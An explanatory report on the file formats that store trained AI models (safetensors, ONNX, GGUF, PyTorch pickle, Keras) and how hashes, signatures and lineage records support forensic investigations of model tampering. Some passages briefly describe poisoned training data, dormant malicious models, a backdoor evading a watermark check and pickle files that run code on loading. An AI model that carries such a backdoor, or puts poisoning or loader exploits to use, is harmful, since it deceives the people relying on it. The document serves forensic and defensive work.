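# Standard file formats for trained AI models, and their use in forensic verification and provenance

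## What a model file contains and what an investigator asks of it

In practice, a trained AI model is a set of files. Developers save a model at the end of training, upload it, compress it, train it further and load it into products, and each step involves reading or writing files that store all or part of the model. These files have no single format. Some formats store little besides the model's numbers, others store much more, and opening a file in some formats can run code on the reader's computer. Forensic verification means using these files and any related records to establish which model they contain, whether anyone altered it and where it came from. One proposal for making this easier is a standard format that would store a model's structure, numbers and training history, along with the values needed to check them. How much such a format would help depends on what a stored model contains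 and what an investigator needs to know about it.

### One small model, from training to disk

*SmolLM2-135M* is a small language model from Hugging Face, a company that runs a model hub, which is a site where people share and download models. It has about 135 million weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. These numbers are arbitrary at the start. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its predictions of what comes next with the actual text, and computes a single number for the error, called the loss. A procedure called the optimiser then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats many times. The weights are stored in arrays called tensors, and the optimiser stores numbers of its own, which change during training.

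Long training runs get interrupted, so developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state at one point in training. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a guide for users of the PyTorch programming library, lists what a checkpoint should hold so that training can resume: the weights, the optimiser's state, the number of passes made over the data and the latest loss. Such a checkpoint is often two to three times the size of the model alone. Developers can publish a model without most of this information. The ten files that the hub listed for SmolLM2-135M in April 2025 included no optimiser state or training code.

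| Part of the model | Where it sits for SmolLM2-135M | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | model.safetensors | 269 MB |
| Description of the architecture | config.json | 704 bytes |
| Tokenizer | tokenizer.json, vocab.json, merges.txt and two small settings files | about 3.4 MB |
| Default settings for producing text | generation_config.json | 111 bytes |
| Model card, a description for readers | README.md | 6.34 kB |
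| Loading code | a separate software library | not among the files |
| Optimiser state | not published | not among the files |

The weights file averages two bytes per weight. The architecture is the structure of computations that use the weights. Its 704 bytes are enough to name a known design (here Llama, a family of language models from Meta) and give its dimensions, but too few to hold the computations themselves. Those are in a library called transformers, which a user installs separately, according to the model card of Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-135M*. The tokenizer cuts text into fragments and gives each a number, since the network works only on numbers. Swapping two entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary could change the model's answers without changing any weights.

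The parts can also change at different times. In the April 2025 listing, the weights were six months old, while the last edit to config.json was five months old. That edit may well have been trivial, but a check of the weights alone would miss it. File names also don't show whether the weights have changed. In *finetune_smollm2_python*, the user lhoestq shares a further-trained copy of the model's chat version, with a weights file also named model.safetensors. That file is 542 MB, about twice the size of the original, as expected if each weight takes four bytes instead of two.

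A serialisation format is a set of rules for saving a model from memory to disk and loading it again. In a code-based format, the main example being Python's pickle, the file contains instructions that the computer carries out on loading, so opening a model from a stranger can mean running code they wrote. A data-only format such as safetensors, which SmolLM2 uses, stores values in a fixed layout and contains no instructions to run.

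A code-based file is usually incomplete. Inkawhich explains that when a developer pickles an entire PyTorch model, the file stores a path to the code that defines the model's class, not the code itself. On another machine, the model may fail to load, or it may load with whatever version of the code is there. PyTorch now treats whole-model saving as a legacy use and recommends saving only the weights. Loading code matters even when every file is intact. Some layers behave differently during training and afterwards, and a programmer who forgets the one-line switch between the two modes will get inconsistent results from an unaltered model.

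### A hospital classifier goes wrong

*On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital that relies on a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. The system recommends microsurgery, radiosurgery or observation based on a patient's age, symptoms, medical and family history and test results. At first it helps the staff make good decisions, but then its recommendations suddenly turn bad. Several patients die, and the hospital hires a digital forensic investigator.

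The investigator starts with six explanations. Three of them are malicious:

- Somebody replaced the model outright.
- Somebody poisoned it gradually, for instance by slipping corrupted examples into the data on which the hospital retrains it.
- The model was malicious from the beginning and the harmful part lay dormant.

The other three are innocent:

- An update to a software library changed how the system runs.
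- A recent code change broke the preprocessing, the step that turns patient records into the model's inputs.
- Staff gave the model new input features and its accuracy fell.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) also raises the possibility that the model worked exactly as built and still produced a harmful answer.

The case is a thought experiment, and nobody tested the method in an actual investigation. Edwards and colleagues display the contents of only one saved model, a PyTorch classifier of iris flowers, in which they could read library names, parameters and function calls as plain text. They warn that an investigator cannot count on finding such text, and should not rely on a file's extension or header to identify the software that produced it.

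### Evidence that survives a challenge

Such an investigator would use digital forensics. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as applying science to identify, collect, examine and analyse data while preserving the data's integrity and a strict record of custody. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) reduces the core to acquisition, authentication and analysis. In the hospital, the investigator would copy the files from the server without altering them, show that the copy matches the originals, and only then work out what went wrong.

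Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that a forensic finding has to withstand an external challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute. An engineer fixing a fault, by contrast, can stop once the system works again. Baggili and Behzadan list four tests of an expert's method in US courts, known as the Daubert guidelines: whether it can be and has been tested, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Methods for examining models vary a good deal in how well they meet these tests. Checking that two files are identical is routine. Tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples is often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun would treat the result as an indicator rather than automatic proof.

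The routine check uses a hash, a short value computed from data. In practice, the hash changes if any bit of the data changes. If the hospital computed the hash of its weights file on the day it approved the classifier, and the investigator gets the same value after the deaths, then the weights are the ones the hospital approved. Courts already accept hashes for authenticating copies. Under Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence (reproduced in Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*), certified data copied from a device or file can need no outside evidence of authenticity if a process of digital identification authenticates the copy. Law Journal Newsletters (2018) notes that parties typically certify hash values for this purpose. According to the official comment on the rule, a match makes it "highly improbable" that the original and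 copy differ.

A stored hash needs protection because somebody who can overwrite it could change the file and save a new hash in its place. Guttman, White and Walraven (2022), in *Digital Evidence Preservation*, advise evidence handlers to compute the hash as close to collection as possible and to keep it apart from the file, beyond the control of the person examining the evidence. Edwards and colleagues propose a similar precaution for models in use, with a read-only database of hashes stored offline and regularly compared against the active models. If a comparison fails, Guttman and colleagues suggest going back to a spare copy, or using separate hashes for separate blocks of the file to narrow down which part is suspect, since a file can change by accident in ways that leave the evidence itself unharmed.

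A hash does not identify who produced a file. A digital signature is a cryptographic value showing that the holder of a given key approved given data. NIST's *digital signature* glossary entry lists three uses for it: verifying the data's origin, verifying its integrity, and preventing the signer from later denying the signature. If the classifier's vendor signed a manifest, which is a list of the model's files with a hash for each, the hospital could check that the list came from the holder of the vendor's key and that nobody had edited it since.

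Chain of custody is the record of who handled a piece of evidence, when and why, following NIST's *chain of custody* entry. A line in it might record which technician copied the classifier from the hospital's server, at what hour, and which laboratory received the copy. Writers on AI sometimes use the term more broadly. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (2026) applies it to a model's transfers during training, distribution, deployment and updates. NIST's *Chain Of Custody* definition for forensic science starts the record when the item is collected. This narrower sense is more useful here because a model's history before collection already has a name.

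Provenance is evidence of who made a model, what they made it from, and whose hands it has passed through. For the classifier, it might consist of the vendor's signature, the download log and the hospital's purchase records. Training lineage is the part of provenance that records the data, code, settings and base models (existing models that developers train further, merge or compress) used to make the model. This record can be very informal. In the repository of Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-135M-Instruct*, the chat version of the small model above, a note on several files gives the name of the repository they were copied from. The name ends in "dpo-ultaf-ep2". The first two fragments look like abbreviations of Direct Preference Optimization, a training method, and UltraFeedback, a dataset. The model card mentions both, but nothing in the note proves that this is what the fragments mean.

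### Four questions

Put to the hospital's classifier, or to any other stored model, the investigator's questions come to four.

1. Identity: is this the model that the developer released, or that the hospital approved?
2. Integrity: did anyone change it, and when?
3. Origin: who made it, and from what?
4. Behaviour: what does it do?

Baggili and Behzadan divide the field similarly. They use "model authentication" for checking that a model is genuine and "model ballistics" for determining its type and who made it. They put its performance and any hidden malicious behaviour under separate headings.

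Investigators need to check identity and integrity separately, because an intact file can still be the wrong model. To establish identity, they need an outside reference, such as a hash from the day the model was approved. To establish integrity, they also need a timeline. The date the file last changed needs support from other records because, as NIST cautions, people can alter logs too. Model files often reveal little about their origin. Edwards and colleagues point out that the investigator may not have the training data, the source code or any earlier version of the model. They add that the usual methods of identifying a programmer by style don't work, because the model file doesn't contain the programmer's code. To examine behaviour, investigators can run the model on logged patient records, test it with inputs designed to fool it, and ask medical experts whether its apparent reasons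 make sense.

Each of the six explanations would leave a different trace on the hospital's disk.

| Explanation | Malicious? | Do the weights change? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | yes | yes | approved hash; download commands in system logs |
| Gradual poisoning | yes | yes, repeatedly | earlier checkpoints; retraining data |
| Dormant malice | yes | no | training lineage; tests of behaviour |
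| Library update | no | no | record of software versions |
| Preprocessing fault | no | no | history of the hospital's code |
| New input features | no | yes, with permission | change records; tests before and after |

Three of the six possible causes change the weights and three don't, but this doesn't separate malice from accident. Either an attack or an authorised upgrade could produce a hash mismatch. A match shows that nobody has tampered with the weights file since approval, which is very useful in the first days of an inquiry, but the cause could still be the dormant fault, the library or the preprocessing code. To distinguish between those, the investigator needs records that may never have been part of the model's files.

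All of this assumes that the hospital has the files. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by access. In a white-box investigation, the investigator has the weights and the training records; in a grey-box one, logs and configuration but no model; and in a black-box one, only inputs, outputs and timing. They also rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly each decays. The contents of a processor's memory come first and may last less than a single request, while weights come eighth and training lineage ninth. These two most durable kinds are the ones a file format could carry, but they usually stay with the developer.

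If the hospital rents its classifier as an online service, the vendor may have updated the model between the deaths and the inquiry. The hospital's investigator lacks what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed output and the exact model, configuration and context that produced it. Without it, the investigator can preserve transcripts, times and whatever version number the vendor reports, but cannot check that number.

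## The argument for a common record

The case for a common format starts from what investigators lack, which the papers that founded AI forensics describe fairly well. In 2019, Baggili and Behzadan defined the field as the scientific and legal methods for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. They sorted the evidence by what the investigator examines: the training process and its data, the hardware and software that host the system, the application around the model, or the model itself.

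Later writers have sorted the evidence differently. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, object that the 2019 definition leaves out cases in which somebody used a properly working AI system to commit a crime. Their Forensic AI Life Cycle (FALC) groups evidence by the stage of a system's life that produces it, from planning and data collection to deployment and use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun start from the investigator's access, while *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* has a separate heading for the record of a model's transfers and updates. These schemes overlap a good deal and touch on file formats at only a few points.

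One of those points is authentication. A developer can watermark a model by training it to give unusual answers to a few chosen inputs, then later use those answers to claim ownership of the model. Baggili and Behzadan thought watermarks could be tampered with or forged, and that hashes could be more reliable. They are surely right that hashes are more reliable for detecting any change. But a watermark can survive some changes that break a hash, so the two aren't really substitutes. The wireless paper describes a classifier for radio devices whose watermark passed verification more than 98% of the time, though it adds that a backdoor attack might still bypass the check.

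Another complaint is the variety of formats. Edwards and colleagues listed the formats of seven popular frameworks, the programming libraries with which developers build models. Scikit-learn used pickle, Apple's Core ML had its own format, Spark ML split each model between two file types, and TensorFlow and Keras each offered two formats. The list is dated (it omits safetensors), but the complaint still makes sense for an examiner who needs a different tool for each file. Variety is also useful, because a model file contains none of its programmer's code, so its format is one of the few clues to the software that produced it. Model ballistics depends on such clues, and a universal format would remove this one unless it had a field for the software's name and version.

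### The argument in steps

None of these papers proposes one file format to hold architecture, weights, lineage and hashes together, and no full proposal elsewhere has come to light. The argument has to come from pieces of several papers. Put in order, it runs:

1. After an incident, somebody must establish a model's identity, integrity, origin and behaviour well enough to survive a challenge.
2. That takes the architecture, the weights, the training lineage and a trustworthy hash.
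3. Today's files hold different subsets of these, and the rest may get lost or stay with the developer.
4. A standard format would keep all four together, where any examiner's software could read them.
5. Developers would fill it in, and investigators could check what they wrote.
6. Nothing simpler would do the same job.
7. So developers should store models in such a format.

The forensic papers support the early steps of the argument, but give much less support to the claims that developers would fill in the record and that nothing simpler would work. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call adoption the harder problem, because developers won't keep records unless doing so takes little effort and is on by default.

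The nearest thing to a complete proposal is a record for checking a training run. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, describes it on behalf of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The record is a hash tree: the developer hashes each item, hashes groups of those hashes together, and repeats this until a single value, the root, stands for everything. The items include:

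- the architecture and the starting weights;
- the loss function, optimisation method, random seeds and other settings;
- a numbered list of hashes for the training examples, and the order in which training used them.

The developer signs the root of the tree. A verifier who receives the finished model checks the signature, recomputes the tree, compares the data with the listed hashes, and repeats the training to see whether it yields the same weights. Berghoff calls for agreement on a standard list of items and a standard tree, so that different parties can check one another's records. Even after a perfect check, the verifier would not know whether the training data contained poisoned examples.

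Repeating a whole training run is often too expensive, so a verifier can instead repeat a random sample of the segments between checkpoints that the developer saved during training. If the developer falsified *a* of the *m* segments and the verifier checks *v* of them, the chance of missing the fraud is about exp(−*a* × *v* / *m*). With 2,500 segments, 5 of them false, and 50 checks, the verifier misses the fraud about 90% of the time.

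The record is also bulky. Berghoff estimates that each checkpoint of a network with about 134 million weights, close to the size of SmolLM2-135M, takes up to a gigabyte, or twice that if the optimiser's numbers are included. At one gigabyte each, 2,500 checkpoints come to 2.5 terabytes, thousands of times the size of SmolLM2's published weights. A developer might keep such a record for an auditor to sample, but nobody would ship it inside a model file. The signed root is only a 32-byte hash and a signature, so it would easily fit in one.

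*CryptoTensors* (2025) extends safetensors by encrypting chosen tensors, signing the file's header and storing the cryptographic details there. Existing safetensors software can still load the file, although the encrypted tensors are useless without the key. CryptoTensors is meant for secure distribution, but its design also suggests that developers could add new records to a format they already use.

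### What each field would add

| Field | Questions it helps with | What an investigator does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Behaviour, sometimes origin | Finds the original code, or guesses from the names and shapes of the tensors |
| Weights | Identity, integrity, behaviour | Queries the running service, or builds an approximate copy from its answers |
| Training lineage | Origin, and behaviour if somebody poisoned the data | Asks the developer for records; compares the model with likely base models |
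| Hashes | Integrity, and identity given an outside reference | Hashes the file on seizure and looks for an older copy in backups |

Without a model's architecture, an examiner may be unable to load its weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that some Keras and PyTorch files hold only weights, so the user has to build the right architecture before loading them.

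Working out which format a file uses is much easier. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 4,023 model repositories downloaded from Hugging Face and used byte patterns in the files to identify how developers had saved each model. For example, files from NumPy, a numerical library, begin with a fixed six-byte marker, and some PyTorch archives contain telltale file names.

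The examiner then needs software to read the contents. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) covers three programs that run language models on a user's own computer. The examiners wrote their own scripts to read the metadata stored in GGUF, a file format that such programs use. The variety of formats evidently slows examiners down, but neither study suggests that it prevented them from doing their work.

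Lineage would add the most, since an investigator can recover so little of it from the other fields. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say it is often the most useful evidence about poisoning and origin, and often the hardest to get. In their invented example, a financial firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm uses its logs to work out how the harm happened, with medium confidence. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the harm was systematic, but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it.

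A lineage record inside the model file would not have helped the firm or the regulator, because neither had the file. The provider would have had to release the record separately. Even then, a list of datasets would only have shown them what to ask for, and a dishonest provider could have written a false one.

A hash inside the file can detect accidental damage, but not tampering by an intruder who can overwrite the hash. The weights are already in the file, so a common format would make them easier to read but not easier to obtain.

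### The precedent of disk images

Digital forensics has faced a similar problem with hard drives. The simplest copy of a seized drive reproduces it sector by sector and leaves no room for the drive's serial number, the examiner's name or the date. Garfinkel, Malan and colleagues warn in *Advanced Forensic Format* that when examiners keep such details elsewhere, they may get lost or attached to the wrong drive.

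Forensic disk-image formats store details of the copying, along with checksums and hashes, in the image file itself. EnCase, a widely used forensic program, has a format derived from the Expert Witness Compression Format (EWF). Its header records the examiner's name, the time of copying and any notes. A checksum follows every 32 kilobytes of data, and a hash of the whole drive comes at the end. Keramics' *Expert Witness Compression Format (EWF)* lists separate hash and digest sections in more recent versions of the format.

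Garfinkel and colleagues designed the Advanced Forensic Format (AFF) as an open alternative to proprietary disk image formats. It accepts any named field, and examiners can hash and sign both the whole image and each part of it. The designers rejected one file layout partly because it might be too complex to explain in court. The same concern would apply to model files.

AFF4 is a complete redesign. Cohen, Garfinkel and Schatz (2009), in *Extending the Advanced Forensic Format to Accommodate Multiple Data Sources, Logical Evidence*, treat metadata as a set of statements, each giving an object, an attribute and a value. The statements can be stored in the evidence file or in an outside database. An analyst who extracts something from an image leaves the original unchanged and writes a new file that refers to it by a unique identifier. A further-trained model could refer to its base model in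 the same way. The Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* dates a more formal AFF4 specification to March 2017, eight years after the paper.

The comparison with models is limited because the person who writes a model's record may have a stake in what it says. An examiner fills in a disk image's header when copying the drive, and normally has no stake in what the drive contains. A developer would fill in a model's record, possibly months before any dispute, and may later be the person under investigation. The hash in a disk image can reveal changes made after the copy, but most questions about a model's origin concern what happened before it.

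Models also change in ways that seized drives should not. AFF signatures cover the uncompressed data, so they remain valid if an examiner later compresses the image. Quantisation, however, discards precision, and nobody can recover the original numbers from the quantised copy, so each copy needs new hashes and someone to sign them.

An investigator who only wants to preserve a seized model can already use a disk image. The examiners in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* hashed their disk images, logged everyone who handled the evidence, and used no special format for the models inside.

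### Which questions a format leaves open

The life-cycle model allows a more direct test of the argument. Staeves and colleagues paired each question an investigator might ask with the traces that could help answer it. They then rated whether investigators can obtain and analyse those traces with established techniques, must adapt existing ones, or need new ones for the analysis.

| Question | Obtaining the evidence | Analysing it |
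|---|---|---|
| Did somebody replace the model during deployment? | Established | Established |
| What are the model's intended purpose and capabilities? | Established | New |
| Has the model memorised particular content? | Established | New |
| Is the model the result of theft? | Adapted | New |

Hashes help most with the question of replacement, which investigators can already handle. The traces of replacement that FALC lists are deployment pipelines, hosting agreements, packaged software and compressed copies of the model. An investigator can compare what the developer sent with what the customer received, whatever the file format.

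Investigators can obtain evidence of a model's purpose and memorised content by established means, but they have no reliable way to interpret it. Staeves and colleagues point out that current methods for explaining a model's output carry errors of unknown size, which makes the results hard to defend in court. They also doubt that anyone can reliably trace a training choice back to an intention. Storing the weights in a standard format wouldn't help with either problem. A lineage field that named the base model might help in cases of theft, but a thief would have good reason to leave it blank.

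One reply is that the ratings are based on the assumption that the traces exist, and established techniques are useless if the developer kept no training records. A requirement to keep these records would give investigators something to collect. This is a good argument for keeping lineage, though it leaves open which file the lineage should go in.

Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to begin with ordinary documents, audits and version histories, and often to treat the model as a last resort. They applied their scheme to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a crash in which a self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian. The Board assigned responsibility to both the developer and the safety driver. Staeves and colleagues found 30 AI-related items in the public files. Most were policies and procedures, and none was a model file. This is a single case, however,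 and a road crash may be a poor guide to a dispute over a stolen model.

The ratings are also judgements. Staeves and colleagues built their list of traces from published work, stopping once at least three relevant publications had added nothing, and they expect the ratings to change as techniques mature. Much of the other work is equally untested. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) uses a fictitious case to illustrate how to link an incident to an AI system, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their procedure a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across a body of real investigations.

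Conceptual papers can show that a record would be relevant to an investigator's questions, but not how often investigations fail because there is no record, or whether developers would keep one accurately. A trial could measure part of the benefit, though none of these papers reports one. It would give examiners a set of altered and unaltered models, with the full record for half of them, and compare error rates with and without the record.

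### The case for a separate manifest

The main objection to a new container is that a signed manifest, published next to the existing files, could carry the same information. It could cover the tokenizer and settings as well as the weights, and the software that loads models would not need to change. A hospital could keep a copy offline, as Edwards and colleagues advise for hashes. A provider that refuses to release its weights could still release the manifest, which would give the financial firm and the regulator a record to examine.

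The best argument for storing a model's record in the same file comes from disk forensics, where separate records go missing. People copy model files between machines and hubs, and can easily leave a second file behind. Garfinkel and colleagues also worried about records being attached to the wrong drive. For models, that danger mostly disappears if the record contains a hash of the model file, since anyone with the file can check whether the two belong together. A record inside the file can still be lost, because software that converts a model to another format may drop any field it doesn't recognise.

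AFF4 allows statements about an evidence file to be stored anywhere, but Cohen and colleagues still find it useful to keep them inside the file, because software without the outside records couldn't otherwise open it. A compromise for models, based on the same reasoning, would keep the architecture and an identifier for the model with the weights, and put lineage, hashes and signatures in a manifest that other people can copy and store. Developers would then need to agree on a list of fields, much as Berghoff proposed for training records, but could leave their file formats largely as they are.

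## What existing file formats record

How many fields developers would have to add depends on which of these their files already hold: the weights, a complete architecture, fields for training lineage and a built-in hash. An architecture is complete here if a program can run the model from the file without already having code for that design. The architecture in SmolLM2's config.json is incomplete because the file gives only the design's name and dimensions.

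### A safetensors file, byte by byte

Safetensors is the simplest of the current formats. Under its specification, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file has three parts in a fixed order:

1. eight bytes that hold a whole number, N;
2. a header of N bytes in JSON, a text notation for names and values;
3. the tensors' numbers, which fill the rest of the file.

Consider a tiny model with two tensors, a 2×2 matrix called "weight" and a list of two numbers called "bias". Each number takes 32 bits, or four bytes, so the matrix needs 16 bytes and the bias needs 8. The header could be:

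```
{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[16,24]}}
```

"F32" stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The offsets count from the start of the data, not the start of the file, and the second offset in each pair is the position just after the tensor's last byte. This header is 120 characters long, so N is 120 and the whole file takes 8 + 120 + 24 = 152 bytes. If the matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the bias is (0.5, −1), the file looks like this in hexadecimal, where 78 means 120:

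| Position in the file | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 78 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | N = 120, smallest byte first |
| 8 to 127 | 7B 22 77 … 7D 7D | The header, from its first bracket to its last |
| 128 to 143 | 00 00 80 3F, 00 00 00 40, 00 00 40 40, 00 00 80 40 | Weight: 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 144 to 151 | 00 00 00 3F, 00 00 80 BF | Bias: 0.5, −1 |

An examiner could decode a Safetensors header by hand. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes a short script that fetches only the first eight bytes of a file on the hub and then its header, so an examiner could list the tensors of a very large model without downloading the weights.

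However, the file does not specify what to do with the six numbers, so programs that read it correctly can still get different results. For the input (1, −1), a program that multiplies the matrix by the input and adds the bias gets (−0.5, −2). A program that treats the input as a row and multiplies in the other order gets (−1.5, −3). Many networks then replace negative results with zero, which would give (0, 0) in either case.

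Tensor names and shapes give some clues about how a model uses its tensors. Tensors called "weight" and "bias" usually belong to a layer that multiplies and adds, and a non-square matrix often fits only one order of multiplication. But developers choose the names, so they may not match what the layer does, and a square matrix fits both orders.

The header can also include a special entry called `__metadata__`, which holds any number of named text values. A developer could record the base model, datasets and training settings there, but Hugging Face doesn't specify names for them, so two developers might record the same fact under different names. The format has no field for a hash.

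The same model can also have more than one valid file. The reference Safetensors library sorts tensors by number type and then by name (in *tensor.rs*), so it would write the bias before the matrix. The header would be 118 characters long, and the library would add two spaces to reach a multiple of eight. This file would also be 152 bytes long and contain the same six numbers, and the library's reader accepts both files, but their hashes would differ.

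### ONNX and the graph of operators

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a model's computations as well as its weights. An ONNX model contains a graph, which is a list of steps. Each step applies an operator, such as matrix multiplication or addition, to named inputs and names the output. For the two-tensor model, the graph would remove the ambiguity in the safetensors file. Its first step would multiply "weight" by the input, in that order, and its second would add "bias" to the result. If the design replaced negative numbers with zero, a third step would do so.

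The definitions of the operators are stored outside the file. ONNX requires each model to name the versions of the operator sets it uses, and a program that doesn't support all of them must reject the model. An examiner can therefore look up the exact definition of a standard operator that applied when the developer saved the model, which a design name like "Llama" doesn't allow. Developers can also create their own operators, and a file that uses one can be incomplete unless the developer built the operator from standard ones and included that definition.

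An ONNX file doesn't always fix the model's weights. It stores them as named tensors called initialisers. If an initialiser has the same name as one of the model's inputs, it is only a default, and a program may let its user supply other numbers instead. In that case, an investigator who found an intact file would still need to check which values the application passed to the model.

ONNX has fields for the name and version of the tool that generated the file. These would preserve a clue that model ballistics would otherwise lose under a universal format. Every model must also include a domain based on the name of the organisation responsible for it, though a forger could enter another organisation's. Developers can add other information as named text values, but ONNX defines only two standard entries for these, the author and the licence.

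The `training_info` field can hold the steps for setting the initial weights and for updating them from a batch of examples. Somebody could use these steps to train the model further, but they don't record how the model was trained or identify the data used.

ONNX has a place for a hash. ONNX files use a general-purpose encoding called Protocol Buffers, which limits each file to two gigabytes, so large models keep their weights in separate files. For each tensor stored this way, the main file gives the location of the weights file and, optionally, the tensor's starting position and length within it. ONNX's *External Data* also describes an optional checksum made with SHA-1, an older hash function.

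The checksum covers only the weights file, and ONNX has no equivalent entry for the main file or for weights stored inside it. The checksum can reveal a change only if software compares it with the weights file. ONNX's *External Data Security* lists the checksum among the entries that the official Python loader accepts, but this doesn't show that the loader checks it against the file. An investigator who hashes only the main file may leave out the weights. If the main file has no checksums, someone could replace the weights file without changing the main file's hash.

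### GGUF and its typed fields

Developers usually train a model with a library such as PyTorch and then convert it to GGUF, the format used by ggml, a software library for running models. A GGUF file opens with the letters GGUF and a version number, currently 3. Then come counts of the tensors and metadata entries, the entries themselves, a list of the tensors with their shapes and positions, and finally the numbers in the tensors.

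Each metadata entry in a GGUF file has a name, a type and a value. There are thirteen types, including whole numbers of several sizes, true-or-false values and lists, whereas Safetensors metadata is all text. A program can therefore read the number of layers from a GGUF file as a number, without having to parse text.

ggml's *gguf.md* requires an entry for the architecture's name and, for Llama models, seven settings, such as the number of layers and the longest text the model was trained to handle. A GGUF file can also contain the tokenizer, in which case a hash of the file would detect a change to the vocabulary, which a check of SmolLM2's weights file would miss.

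A program can load a model from a GGUF file only if it already supports the model's design, although one of the format's stated aims is for the file to contain all the information needed. The specification lists a stored graph of computations as a future extension that still needs discussion. The two-tensor model would be awkward to store in GGUF because its design has no name that existing programs would recognise.

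GGUF has much the best fields for lineage. A developer can record:

- the number of base models and, for each, its name, author, version, organisation and web address;
- the source from which somebody converted the file;
- the datasets used in training;
- the person who quantised the model.

Someone who compressed SmolLM2-135M could use these fields to point back to Hugging Face's original. All of them are optional, so a missing entry means only that the information is unknown. The base-model fields can hold a unique identifier but not a hash of the base model's file, so an investigator can't use them to confirm which copy the developer started from. There are no standard fields for the training code, the random seeds or most of the other settings that Berghoff would have a developer sign.

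An adapter is a small file of adjustments to a base model, and it only works properly with the right one. The ggml specification has yet to define metadata that would make an adapter "match an existing model exactly", and lists this as a remaining task. One way would be to record a hash of the base model's weights.

GGUF also has a naming convention that puts some of this information in the file name. For example, "Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B-F16.gguf" gives the model's name, its size (eight billion weights) and how the weights are stored (as 16-bit numbers). The convention isn't meant to be perfectly readable by software, and anyone can rename a file.

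### PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow files

PyTorch files are harder to describe because pickle can store almost any Python object. Usually, as PyTorch recommends, the file holds a dictionary that maps names to tensors. Such a file contains roughly the same information as a safetensors file and omits the same things. A checkpoint also stores the state of the training run, under names the developer chooses.

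A pickle file might contain no weights. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a tensor class that saves only the name of a function and the name of another file. When Python loads the pickle file, it calls the function, which reads the weights from the other file. A hash of the pickle file would not cover those weights. To inspect such a file safely, an examiner has to read its instructions without executing them.

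Keras has used two main containers. Older Keras files use HDF5, a general format for scientific data, and the current native format is a ZIP archive. Both hold the weights and a description of the layers if the developer saves the whole model. That description is enough to rebuild layers that come with Keras, but rebuilding a layer that the developer wrote usually also requires its original code. The native archive also records the Keras version and the date of saving.

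The software that reads HDF5 files is hard to vouch for because it is so large. Hugging Face put the HDF5 library at 210,000 lines of code, against about 400 for safetensors. The safetensors figure is out of date, as its main source file alone now runs past 600 lines, comments included, but the HDF5 library is still far larger.

TensorFlow's SavedModel is a directory with one file for the graph and others for the weights and any extra material, such as a vocabulary. Because the directory includes the graph, a computer with TensorFlow can run the model without any other files, much as a program can run an ONNX file if it supports the file's operators. Recent versions of TensorFlow also write a small fingerprint file with several 64-bit hashes of the contents. These hashes help distinguish saved models, but they are too short to rule out deliberate forgery.

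Two earlier interchange formats are the Predictive Model Markup Language (PMML) and the Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF). PMML dates from the 1990s and describes models such as regressions and decision trees in text, including their structure and learned values. It has fields for the program that produced the file and the time it was produced, and an element for describing the training run, although the standard doesn't specify what that element should contain. NNEF, which the Khronos Group published in 2018, pairs a text description of a neural network's operations with separate files of weights and serves roughly the same purpose as ONNX. Neither format has a built-in hash to protect the model.

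### The formats compared

| Format | Weights | Complete architecture | Lineage | Built-in hash | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch pickle files | Usually | No; at most a path to the code | No standard fields, but room for anything | None | Secondary accounts |
| Keras files | Yes | For standard layers, if the developer saved the whole model | Software version and date in the native format | None | Secondary accounts |
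| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes | Yes, for TensorFlow | No standard training record | Short fingerprints in recent versions | Secondary accounts |
| ONNX | Yes, often in separate files | Yes, given the operator definitions | Producing tool, domain, author, licence; free text | Optional SHA-1 for separate weights files | Specification |
| Safetensors | Yes | No | Free text only | None | Specification |
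| GGUF | Yes | No; name and settings only | Base models, sources, datasets; all optional | None | Specification |

The "hash" column leaves out simple checksums that catch accidental damage. For example, PyTorch files and native Keras files are usually ZIP archives, which store a checksum for each item.

No format in the table has the full record. ONNX records structure best and GGUF records lineage best, so a developer who wanted both today would have to publish two files, or one file and a manifest. The missing hash matters least, because anyone who tampered with a file could also overwrite its hash. The missing lineage is more serious, but it would be easy to reduce the gap. Safetensors and ONNX already accept free text, so developers could agree on a list of field names, perhaps borrowed from GGUF, without changing either format.

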